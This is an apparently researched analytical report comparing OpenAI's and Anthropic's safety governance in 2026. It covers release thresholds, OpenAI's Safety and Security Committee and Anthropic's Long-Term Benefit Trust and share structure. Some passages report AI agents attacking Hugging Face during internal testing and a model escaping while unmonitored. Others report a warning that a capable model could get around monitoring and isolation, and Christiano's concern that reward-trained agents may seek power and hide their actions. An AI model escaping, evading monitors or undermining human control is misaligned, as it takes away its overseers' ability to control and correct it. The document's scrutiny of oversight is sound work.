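OpenAI and Anthropic guard in different ways against the temptation to lower their safety standards when a competitor is careless. OpenAI restricts what it may do in that situation, including by requiring itself to remain safer than the competitor, but leaves the decision with its chief executive. Anthropic requires a fuller written explanation, with an analysis of competitors and of its own efforts to warn the public, and takes the final decision out of the executives' hands. Anthropic's approach looks stronger if its directors and trustees are prepared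 to refuse approval. If they tend to agree with management, OpenAI's requirement may do more good.

#### Training and changes to the policy

Anthropic has dropped its pledge to stop training if it could not make a model safe, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported. It now commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

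In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make the same kind of argument. It must then match their precautions before continuing. If one careless competitor is close behind, neither commitment applies. Anthropic made clear in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but in that case pausing is at its discretion.

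Changing the policy takes more people at Anthropic than at OpenAI. The chief executive and the RSO propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the LTBT, so management can't lower a threshold on its own to release a model. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record what has changed.

Still, the five versions that took effect between February and July 2026 suggest that approval is not slow. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy, even though it was easy to get the impression that it had given up that ability.

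### The two procedures side by side

| Decision | OpenAI (framework of April 2025) | Anthropic (RSP version 3.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Has the model crossed a threshold? | The SAG assesses; the chief executive or a delegate has the final say | The chief executive and the RSO, when they approve the risk assessment |
| Are the safeguards good enough? | The SAG recommends; the chief executive or a delegate decides | The chief executive and the RSO |
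| May training go on? | The chief executive or a delegate; the company must halt at Critical until it has set a standard for safeguards | The chief executive and the RSO; the company must delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
| May staff use the model? | The chief executive or a delegate; a model with High cyber ability needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use | The chief executive and the RSO; the company must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding significantly greater risks |
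| May the company release it? | The chief executive or a delegate; the board may reverse the decision | The chief executive and the RSO |
| May competitors' behaviour justify more risk? | The chief executive or a delegate, under strict conditions | The board and the LTBT must both approve |
| Who can change the framework? | The SAG recommends; the chief executive or a delegate decides | The chief executive and the RSO propose; the board approves after consulting the LTBT |

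### A cyber doubt, one week before launch

In another version of the earlier example, the company still plans to release its model on Monday, but its testers report a week ahead that they can't rule out the highest level of cyber ability.

At OpenAI, the report goes to the SAG. Asking for deeper research is the option that best fits the evidence, but it may require security experts or outside testers, and a week is very little time for that. The group can also be cautious because of the doubt, before it reaches a formal conclusion. OpenAI did something similar with Astra in August, when it tightened controls based on what Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* described as a preliminary assessment.

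Suppose the SAG recommends a delay on Thursday. The chief executive or a delegate can accept or reject this without anyone else's sign-off. The chief executive also has a strong reason to resist the Critical label. The April 2025 framework contains detailed safeguards for High models but no standard for Critical ones, so a finding of Critical would halt further development as well as the launch. The chief executive could avoid both by concluding that the company hasn't shown the model to be Critical, which would be true on Thursday.

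The framework sets no deadline for telling the directors about this launch. If they hear of it in time, the board can reverse the decision or the SSC can order a halt. Employees can report a suspected breach of the framework. OpenAI has to publish its reasons for going ahead with a major launch, but only after customers have the model.

The safety reviews OpenAI described in November improve these odds, because a model that has not passed by Monday stays in internal use, where it could still do harm.

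At Anthropic, the same test result wouldn't cross a threshold, because the RSP has none for cyber capabilities. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic could still include cyberattacks in a Risk Report, where it has to explain how it chooses which risks to assess. It also addresses the requirements of laws such as California's in separate documents.

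The chief executive and the RSO would still make the decision, and the RSO could refuse. The rule on notifying the board and the trust applies when the executives approve a Risk Report, and the next report might be three months away. If one of the trustees' regular briefings fell that week, they could demand an outside review. But Anthropic gives reviewers 30 days to comment, and the RSP doesn't let the trustees hold the model back while they wait. The directors could instruct the chief executive to delay, but they would be using their ordinary authority as a board, not a power in the RSP.

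If the doubt is about new biological weapons, Anthropic does have a threshold to apply and has said which protections it plans, including filters that block dangerous requests at least as well as its current ones. The same two executives still decide. They need the board and the LTBT to agree only if they justify the release by arguing that competitors' models are already as dangerous. Under Anthropic's rules, the number of people who must agree therefore depends less on how dangerous the model is than on how the executives justify releasing it.

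### Who does the work behind the decision?

Chief executives, officers and directors mostly rely on assessments that others write. In August 2026, a dispute broke out over whether OpenAI still had the team that wrote its assessments.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Constantin's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed the report on 17 August and noted that the company described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. No employees seem to have lost their jobs in the change.

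An OpenAI spokesperson disputed the story, saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin's article, updated on 18 August, included this denial and an admission that The Next Web should have sought comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

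Both accounts say that senior staff are responsible for separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, but they disagree about whether these people still make up a team. Constantin argued that no single team now had an overall view. OpenAI's reply implies that Jain has one. A report in Business Standard in early September described both Jain and Amelia Glaese, a vice president, as overseeing safety work, but did not explain how they divided it.

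Someone does need to assess the risks together, because they can combine. OpenAI warns in its framework that a model with strong cyber abilities that can also act alone for long periods might get around the company's monitoring and isolation. It could then undermine OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. A specialist in cyber attacks or in autonomy might understand one of these abilities and miss the other. But specialists who work beside the people who build the models may hear about a new ability sooner and design better tests for it. The dispute produced no evidence on whether testing had improved or worsened.

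The framework doesn't require OpenAI to keep a Preparedness team. It makes the SAG and the leader of the safety organisation responsible for oversight, and the chief executive or a delegate responsible for resources. It doesn't say which unit must write the reports or how many people should work on them. OpenAI could therefore reorganise or close the team without changing the framework or granting itself an exception. The SAG would keep all its formal duties but might receive less detailed reports.

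The Hugging Face attack shows how much can go wrong at this earlier stage. Monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated the model's abilities (reported by Constantin in August). A group like the SAG can't recommend safeguards against an ability it hasn't been told to expect.

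## What can OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee order, and how independent is it?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require the company to fix a safety problem before releasing a model, or stop the release. It has formally asked for a delay at least twice, but OpenAI has not named the models involved. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit parent. Its chair does not sit on the commercial company's board, but most committee members appear to. By September 2026, OpenAI had not published the documents that set out the committee's powers in full.

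### Three versions in seventeen months

OpenAI's board created the committee on 28 May 2024. Earlier that month, Ilya Sutskever and the safety researcher Jan Leike had left the company, and Leike had accused it of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). The committee was led by four directors, who were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Bret Taylor, who chaired both the committee and the full board. Five senior employees also sat on it, including the heads of preparedness and security. The committee had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024).

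In this form, the committee was advisory and not very independent. Six of the nine original members, including Altman, worked for OpenAI, whose safety decisions they were reviewing. Altman could help write a recommendation and then vote on it as a director. Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of US Cyber Command, joined in June. OpenAI later added Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, while Altman was still a member.

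At the end of the 90 days, the committee recommended that it become an independent oversight committee of the board. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced the change in September, with Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. Altman left the committee. Company leaders would brief it on safety evaluations for major releases, and it could delay a release until they had dealt with its concerns. OpenAI wrote that the committee would exercise this oversight "along with the full board", so it was unclear whether the four members could hold back a model that the other directors wanted to release.

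The third version came out of OpenAI's restructuring. In December 2024 the company had proposed that the nonprofit do charitable work in fields such as health care and education but no longer control the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and were reviewing the plan. OpenAI changed it under pressure from them. In October 2025 the two officials agreed not to object to a revised plan in return for 20 commitments, by the count in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Not For Private Gain is a campaign against the restructuring by lawyers, policy advocates and a former OpenAI employee. One of the commitments kept the committee with the nonprofit.

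Kolter thought the agreements largely confirmed authority the committee already had, according to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025). If he is right, the committee gained little new power in 2025, but its existing power became harder to take away. OpenAI's directors could previously have withdrawn it with a vote, but doing so now would also break a promise to two public officials.

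### What the committee may require

The fullest public statement of the committee's powers is a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025). Delaware's terms are very similar, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The committee has four main powers:

- It oversees and reviews the safety and security practices of OpenAI and the companies it controls, in both developing and deploying models.
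- It can require "mitigation measures", up to and including a halt to the release of a model, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.
- It has an "effective approval right" over the commercial company's actions on safety and security. The company and the Foundation must sign a contract to this effect and give the California attorney general a copy.
- Its chair may attend every meeting of the commercial board and that board's committees. The chair also receives everything the company regularly sends its directors, and anything further they get about safety and security.

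Because the committee can halt a model that meets the thresholds, it can act when it thinks the thresholds are inadequate, as well as check whether staff applied them correctly. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has no threshold for harm to users' mental health, which Kolter counts among the committee's concerns. If members thought a new chatbot would make vulnerable people worse off, they could hold it back even if it had passed every test in the framework.

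The approval right could be stronger still, because a model that needs the committee's approval cannot launch until members agree. But under the memorandum, the right must be consistent with practice before the restructuring, and the Preparedness Framework, which predates the restructuring, has no step at which the committee must approve a launch. The contract may settle whether launches need approval, but OpenAI has not made it public.

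It is also unclear how much power the committee has over training and internal testing. Its oversight covers development, and a "mitigation measure" could plausibly include stopping a training run or an internal test. But the strongest measure the text names is a halt to release, and a company that wanted to resist could argue that the committee can't order anything stronger. This matters in practice because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during internal testing.

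### Only the mission

When deciding safety and security matters, directors of OpenAI's commercial company may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". This rule, set out in the company's certificate of incorporation, covers decisions by both the commercial board and the SSC. A director who votes for an expensive delay on safety grounds therefore doesn't have to justify it financially. Directors of an ordinary PBC would have to weigh those other interests too.

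Not For Private Gain calls this the most important of the concessions, but says the rule should also explicitly cover other decisions in which profit and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

The rule excludes financial reasons, but it doesn't require caution. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. A director could sincerely believe that a quick release serves this mission because the product will help millions of people, or because a careless competitor would otherwise take the lead. The rule permits both arguments, and they often favour the same decision as the financial ones. An attorney general who suspected that money had influenced a vote would have to show that the director's stated reasons were not the real ones.

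OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). This probably doesn't alter the directors' legal duty, because the California memorandum defines the mission as the one in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation, which was to stay the same. The change could still influence directors who think of the mission in its shorter form.

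### The Foundation's hold on the commercial board

Only the Foundation can appoint the commercial company's directors, and it can also remove them, so it could replace a board that ignored the SSC. It holds these powers through its Class N shares, which only its own board can decide to give up. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or its governance guidelines, to sell the business or major assets, or to give other shares a vote on directors.

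Other shareholders can remove directors too. According to Not For Private Gain, this takes a two-thirds vote, and they can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation's own shares make such a vote difficult to win. If there were 100 shares with one vote each, removing a director would take 67 votes, and the Foundation would have 26. If it voted against removal, the others would need 67 of the remaining 74 votes, or about nine in ten. If new share issues reduced the Foundation's stake to 15, they would need 67 of 85, or fewer than eight in ten. Even if they removed a director, they could not choose the replacement, because only the Foundation appoints directors.

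OpenAI expects to sell shares to the public in 2027, according to Mint's *OpenAI had 'rough' first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's powers, but it would probably bring in many more outside shareholders. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the committee's contract will survive a listing.

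### Who could enforce the agreements?

If the company defied a committee order, the Foundation could replace the company's directors or presumably sue under the contract. If the committee failed to act, the attorneys general of Delaware and California would be the obvious enforcers. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". In California, the San Francisco Superior Court would hear any dispute over the memorandum, which ends only if both sides agree in writing.

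The attorneys general don't have to wait for a scandal to learn what is going on. Under the California memorandum:

- members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the company every quarter;
- the Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a material cut to its Class N rights;
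- the attorney general can hire experts to study such a change, at the Foundation's expense;
- the Foundation must give advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority.

None of these terms gives the attorney general a vote on whether to release a model. The memorandum also has no schedule of fines, so the main threat is a lawsuit. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could intervene if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, and it quotes Delaware's Kathy Jennings saying "we are not shy to go into the courtroom". But a lawsuit is slower than a product launch, and it would need evidence of what members knew and why they voted as they did. In 2025 the campaign urged the attorneys general to make the committee record its reasons at the time of each important decision, but the published terms don't require this.

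### Two formal requests for delay

In November 2025, Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. He answered a similar question on 12 May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the transcript, in which he said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that members had often asked for more information or data before their final review, that this had also delayed models, and that the committee had met no pushback.

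This is the best public evidence that the committee affects what OpenAI does. Kolter had an interest in presenting it as effective, since Musk's lawyers were accusing the company of neglecting safety, but lying would have been perjury. His reference to a "final review" suggests that OpenAI usually waits for the committee's review before releasing a model, which is closer to an approval right than to a power used only in an emergency.

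Neither he nor OpenAI has said when the committee made the two requests, how long the delays lasted or what OpenAI changed before release. His testimony is consistent with either a three-day wait for a missing test result or a three-month wait for better safeguards. Both requests may also have come before the attorneys general backed the committee's powers in October 2025.

Kolter spoke of requests rather than orders. Executives may have agreed because members persuaded them, because they expected an order if they refused, or because the delay mattered little to them. The lack of pushback could mean either that executives accept the committee's authority or that members have never asked for something executives badly wanted to refuse.

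### An undefined remit and no known staff

Not For Private Gain's update of September 2026 is the most detailed public check on whether OpenAI has kept its side of the agreements. Its authors are not neutral. OpenAI served one of them, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, with a subpoena at his home during the Musk lawsuit. But they do credit OpenAI where they find evidence. Based on Kolter's testimony, they rate it compliant on the power to halt releases.

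Critics complain that nobody outside OpenAI knows what "safety and security" covers. The board defined the committee's authority in a written resolution dated 15 September 2024, and the contract with the company should define the committee's approval right. OpenAI had published neither document by September 2026. Not For Private Gain asks, for example, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which could count as a security matter or as ordinary business. A narrow definition would also weaken the mission-only rule, which applies only to safety and security.

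Kolter takes a broad view, telling O'Brien that the committee's concerns included bioweapons, cyberattacks, the theft of model weights, agents that leak data and the effects of chatbots on mental health. A loose definition can help the committee, since a fixed list from 2025 might leave out a danger that appears in 2027. But in a dispute, the company's lawyers would rely on the contract rather than the chair's comments to a reporter.

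The lack of staff may be a bigger problem. The committee's members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone working full-time on oversight, although it had hired people to make grants. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and still had no chief executive in September. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo emphasized this in his closing argument, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

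Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the commercial company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, which the Foundation isn't set up to do. Still, that description is odd for a body whose committee can stop the company's products, and it may help explain why the Foundation hired grantmakers first.

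The California memorandum gives the Foundation a right to more help. The company must provide, free of charge, the staff, models and tools that the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. The Foundation can also afford to hire people itself. It is now the largest US charity, with $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which relays a New York Times report. Much of that is its stake in OpenAI, but in March it planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year. Twenty analysts at $1 million each would cost 2% of that $1 billion.

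If the committee has no staff, it is because the directors of its parent have chosen not to provide any. The committee has regular contact with OpenAI's safety and security teams, as the company announced in 2024, but those teams answer to management.

### The same people on two boards

When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the commercial board. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer, which Not For Private Gain sees as a possible conflict of interest. A majority of the commercial board must be independent, but the board itself decides whether a director's outside ties compromise their judgement.

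By October 2026, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sat on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a website where critics graded the company's first year under the agreements. The Foundation's directors can dismiss the company's directors, so nine of the eleven people with that power are subject to it. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) noted that OpenAI had not answered a reporter's questions about how it would protect the Foundation's independence. The agreements do require directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on their duties to each, provided by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

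The overlap has some advantages. Directors who sit on the commercial board hear about its plans early and firsthand, whereas a separate Foundation board would depend on briefings. The mission-only rule also gives directors the same legal duty on both boards when they deal with safety. But a rule about what directors may consider can't stop them from caring about the company's success. Aprill, the nonprofit-law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that for directors with both roles "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

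The Foundation has its own financial interest in OpenAI's growth. It owns shares and holds a warrant that will give it more if OpenAI's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed and could bias the SSC's decisions. Even directors who don't sit on the commercial board serve a charity that would be much richer if OpenAI grew quickly.

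The SSC is more independent than the full board. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are still members, the committee has five people, two of whom serve only the Foundation. Those two would need one colleague from the commercial board to form a majority, although OpenAI has not published the committee's voting rules.

The full Foundation board still has authority over the committee. It can't abolish the committee's power to halt releases without breaking the agreements, but the agreements don't protect members from removal or guarantee Kolter's position beyond the date of the restructuring. They require only that the chair sit on the Foundation's board and not on the company's. A board majority that found the committee too strict could therefore replace its members without changing its powers.

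### Paul Christiano joins

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and became an adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates frontier models. He remains an adviser there but will take no part in its work on OpenAI or any of its model evaluations.

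Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards. But the Foundation's own notice and Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* describe him as a non-voting observer on the commercial board. This means he can listen to the company's directors but is not a director himself.

OpenAI had promised that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director besides the SSC's chair would serve only the Foundation. Christiano joined seven weeks before the deadline. He clearly satisfies Delaware's version of the promise, which requires at least two Foundation directors who are not on the commercial board. California's version is ambiguous because it requires "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) to serve only there. Christiano counts if "current" means in office at the deadline. If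 it means already on the board in October 2025, an existing director would have had to give up their commercial seat.

The second reading fits Delaware's terms better, and even the *OpenAI Report Card*, which called the appointment "the bare minimum", accepts that it met the requirement. The stricter reading would have made little difference to the balance of the board, leaving eight of ten directors on both boards instead of nine of eleven.

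Critics also suspected OpenAI of using the appointment for publicity after a summer of safety incidents. That may have been part of the motive, but Christiano was an inconvenient choice. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and called the figures a rough statement of his beliefs, not the output of a model.

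Christiano argues that AI systems may soon be able to do all of the work of AI research, perhaps within months and perhaps not for several years. Each improvement would then produce better automated researchers, which could make further improvements. He thinks six months of this might improve algorithms more than the field has since the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, was invented nearly a decade ago. Developers also train AI agents to maximize reward, which may lead the agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done. If very rapid progress arrived before anyone had solved this problem, he expects that people would permanently lose control, and that most of them could die.

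Christiano said he was joining because OpenAI could significantly reduce the danger if it "rises to the occasion". He said his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices. He also wants developers to slow down where necessary and to share evidence about how well their safeguards work.

The danger Christiano describes would arise inside a company, while AI systems were improving their successors, so halting releases might do nothing to prevent it. To address this, his main concern, the committee would have to use its less certain powers over development. He also urged the public to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but the committee he has joined has so far given outsiders very little to verify.

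His appointment addresses some of the criticism of the committee. He has the technical knowledge that Not For Private Gain had asked for in a new director, and he makes the committee less dependent on people who sit on the commercial board. But he is another part-time member and can't do the work of a full-time staff.

### The first annual report

OpenAI's commercial company must publish a report at least once a year showing progress towards the mission. Not For Private Gain found that none had appeared by early September 2026 and expected the first soon, since the restructuring took place the previous October. It is unclear whether OpenAI has published one since. The memorandum sets no calendar date, so the company might argue that its first report is due only after a full year has ended.

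The campaign wants the report to explain when the SSC has delayed models, what staff it has and what executives told it about safety incidents before the attack on Hugging Face. It also wants OpenAI to say how directors handle their duties to two boards. These disclosures would answer many of the open questions about the committee, but the memorandum doesn't require any of them, and OpenAI could meet the memorandum's terms with a report about useful products and new research that never mentioned the SSC.

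## How does Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust control the board, and who can overrule it?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, although it can choose and remove only three of them without anyone else's consent. It has no disclosed power to stop a release or dismiss the chief executive. The founders can't outvote the trust on its own seats, but they may be able to change its powers if employees vote with them.

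### Why the founders wanted a trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), which allows its directors to put safety ahead of profit. But shareholders normally elect a PBC's directors, and they might replace directors who cost them money. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, sets out the legal case for the design and presents the trust as a supplement to the basic PBC form. A special class of shares lets the trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, elect some of the directors. The original design also entitled the trustees to advance notice of certain major board actions.

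The LTBT is a Delaware purpose trust, so its trustees serve a stated purpose rather than looking after property for named people. That purpose follows Anthropic's own, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The trust holds a single Class T share, which gives no claim on profits and which the trustees can't sell, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. The trust therefore loses no money if a delayed product lowers Anthropic's share price.

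The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, becomes wealthier as the business it oversees gains value. The LTBT does not have this incentive to favour growth, but it also has far less money to hire its own analysts.

### Choosing the trustees

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee, according to the final prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on the number of terms.

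The trustees choose their own successors, so management can't fill the trust with friends. Schuett and colleagues recommended the same rule for AI ethics boards. But the rule makes it hard for outsiders to replace trustees who have become too comfortable with management. Because terms are short, a trustee who keeps disagreeing with the others presumably needs their support every year to stay.

Four of the trust's five seats were filled when Anthropic went public. One trustee was Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October 2026. UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* lists the other three as Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Shah chairs the trust, and Bernanke joined in July 2026.

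### From one seat to four

Anthropic created the Class T stock in 2023, when it closed a funding round. At first the trust could elect one of five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company met fundraising targets. Under the old charter, the last step was due on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Because the board made that determination, the directors had some influence over the date.

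In May 2025 the trust selected Reed Hastings, the chairman of Netflix, for the board. He joined Dario Amodei, the chief executive, Daniela Amodei, the president, the investor Yasmin Razavi and Jay Kreps, who runs the data company Confluent, according to the L.A. Times' *Netflix chairman Reed Hastings joins board of AI giant Anthropic* (2025). Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan followed in 2026, bringing the board to seven. When Narasimhan was appointed in April, Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors were now a majority. By elimination, the trust's appointees were Kreps, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan.

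Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, asked in an online discussion before the listing whether the trust really elected a majority of the board, and answered "Kinda". His caution was reasonable, because the prospectus later showed that one of the four seats comes with a condition.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and listed on Nasdaq on 19 November. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes how Anthropic divides votes and profits among five classes of stock.

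| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters | No |
| A | Public investors, and the founders as individuals | One per share, together 49.9% of votes on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
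| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also compares the structure with that of the New York Times. The Times is the closest match for Class T because a family trust holds special shares that elect most of its board.

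The founders' Class F share gains votes as the number of Class A votes rises. If investors hold 1,000 Class A votes, the Class F share carries about 1,004. If Anthropic issues another 1,000 Class A shares, that rises to about 2,008. New investors can therefore never dilute the founders' majority.

Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of them can decide. Together they own about 10% of Anthropic, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Their holdings are nearly equal, so four people with roughly 6% of the company can settle any general vote. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not one of the seven, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

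Public investors have a say if the founders deadlock and enough shareholders take part. The Class F votes then generally divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. If Class A holders split 60 to 40, the Class F votes do too, and the Class A majority wins. This is a small exception to the claim in the L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) that public shareholders will have "zero voice" in how the company is run.

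None of these votes can remove a director the trust elects. The founders' 50.1% gives them three seats, and even an investor who bought every Class A share on the market would not get a fourth seat.

### The condition on the fourth seat

The trust elects three directors outright, and the general vote elects three more. The trust also nominates the seventh director, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. The founders are expected to control this committee, according to a HeadTopics article based on an Associated Press report. Zinner also mentions an extra approval for one of the trust's four seats.

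The seventh director can break a tie between the other six. Under the consent rule, both sides must accept this person at the time of appointment, and neither can easily remove them afterwards. The rule protects the founders from a sudden attempt by the trust to take over the company, but it also makes the trust's four-of-seven majority less secure than it appears.

Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies in which one holder elects most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because the trust holds that power. According to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard, Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee. The trust's power to elect most of the board therefore allows a founder to sit on the committee that can refuse the trust its fourth director.

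A board normally appoints its own committees, so four trust-elected directors voting together, but not three, might be able to change the nominating committee's membership, unless Anthropic's rules prevent it.

### The safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. Its two members, Narasimhan and Liddell, are not Anthropic executives. Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis and has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. That experience is useful because drug companies have to show regulators evidence of safety before they can sell a drug. Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, and deputy White House chief of staff in the first Trump administration (Anthropic).

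Reuters reported who sits on the committee but did not mention any power to halt a release, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) leaves release decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Board committees usually study a subject more closely than the full board can and report back to it. If this one does the same, its two members could question executives about test results and recommend a delay, but they would need the votes of two more directors to impose one. By contrast, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require a halt itself.

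### The trustees object to a release

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a model on a Monday, and the two executives have approved it. The Wednesday before, the trustees learn that testers still have a serious doubt about the model's safety, but management wants to go ahead.

The trustees first have to agree among themselves, which means three of the four must object if they decide by simple majority, as they do for appointments. They can then tell management and the board that the release is a mistake. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* describes advising leaders on major decisions about AI risk as part of the trust's work. Under the RSP, the trustees can also request an outside review of a Risk Report, but neither step stops the launch.

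NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found nothing in the prospectus that gives the trustees direct power to dismiss CEO Dario Amodei. They would therefore have to act through the board, where four votes make a majority if all seven directors attend. If the three directors elected by the general vote supported management, all four of the others would have to vote for dismissal.

| What the other directors do | Votes for delay | Votes against | Result |
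|---|---|---|---|
| All four trust-elected directors agree with the trustees | 4 | 3 | The board orders a delay |
| All four support management | 0 | 7 | The release goes ahead |
| The trust replaces the three it fully controls, and the seventh director still supports management | 3 | 4 | The release goes ahead |
| The trust replaces those three, and the seventh director changes sides | 4 | 3 | The board orders a delay |
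| The trust replaces those three, and the seventh director resigns | 3 | 3 | The motion fails and the release goes ahead |

The trust doesn't need to replace anyone if its directors already share its concerns. If they don't, it can replace the three it fully controls, but it also needs the seventh director to vote for delay. The nominating committee can refuse to remove this director, and can reject a substitute if the seat becomes vacant. A tie also favours management, because the two executives have already approved the release and the board has to act to reverse it.

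The trust could also run short of time. It may be able to remove a director quickly, since it holds the only Class T share and doesn't need to persuade thousands of shareholders. But it must also find three people willing to join the board in the middle of a dispute. They would have a legal duty to inform themselves before voting, and at first they would know little about the model except what the trustees and executives had told them.

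With four votes, the new board could tell Amodei to withhold the model and dismiss him if he refused, even without an explicit rule that management must defer to it on releases. After Monday, the board could still vote to withdraw the model or restrict access, but it could not undo harm that users had already done.

#### How the others could respond

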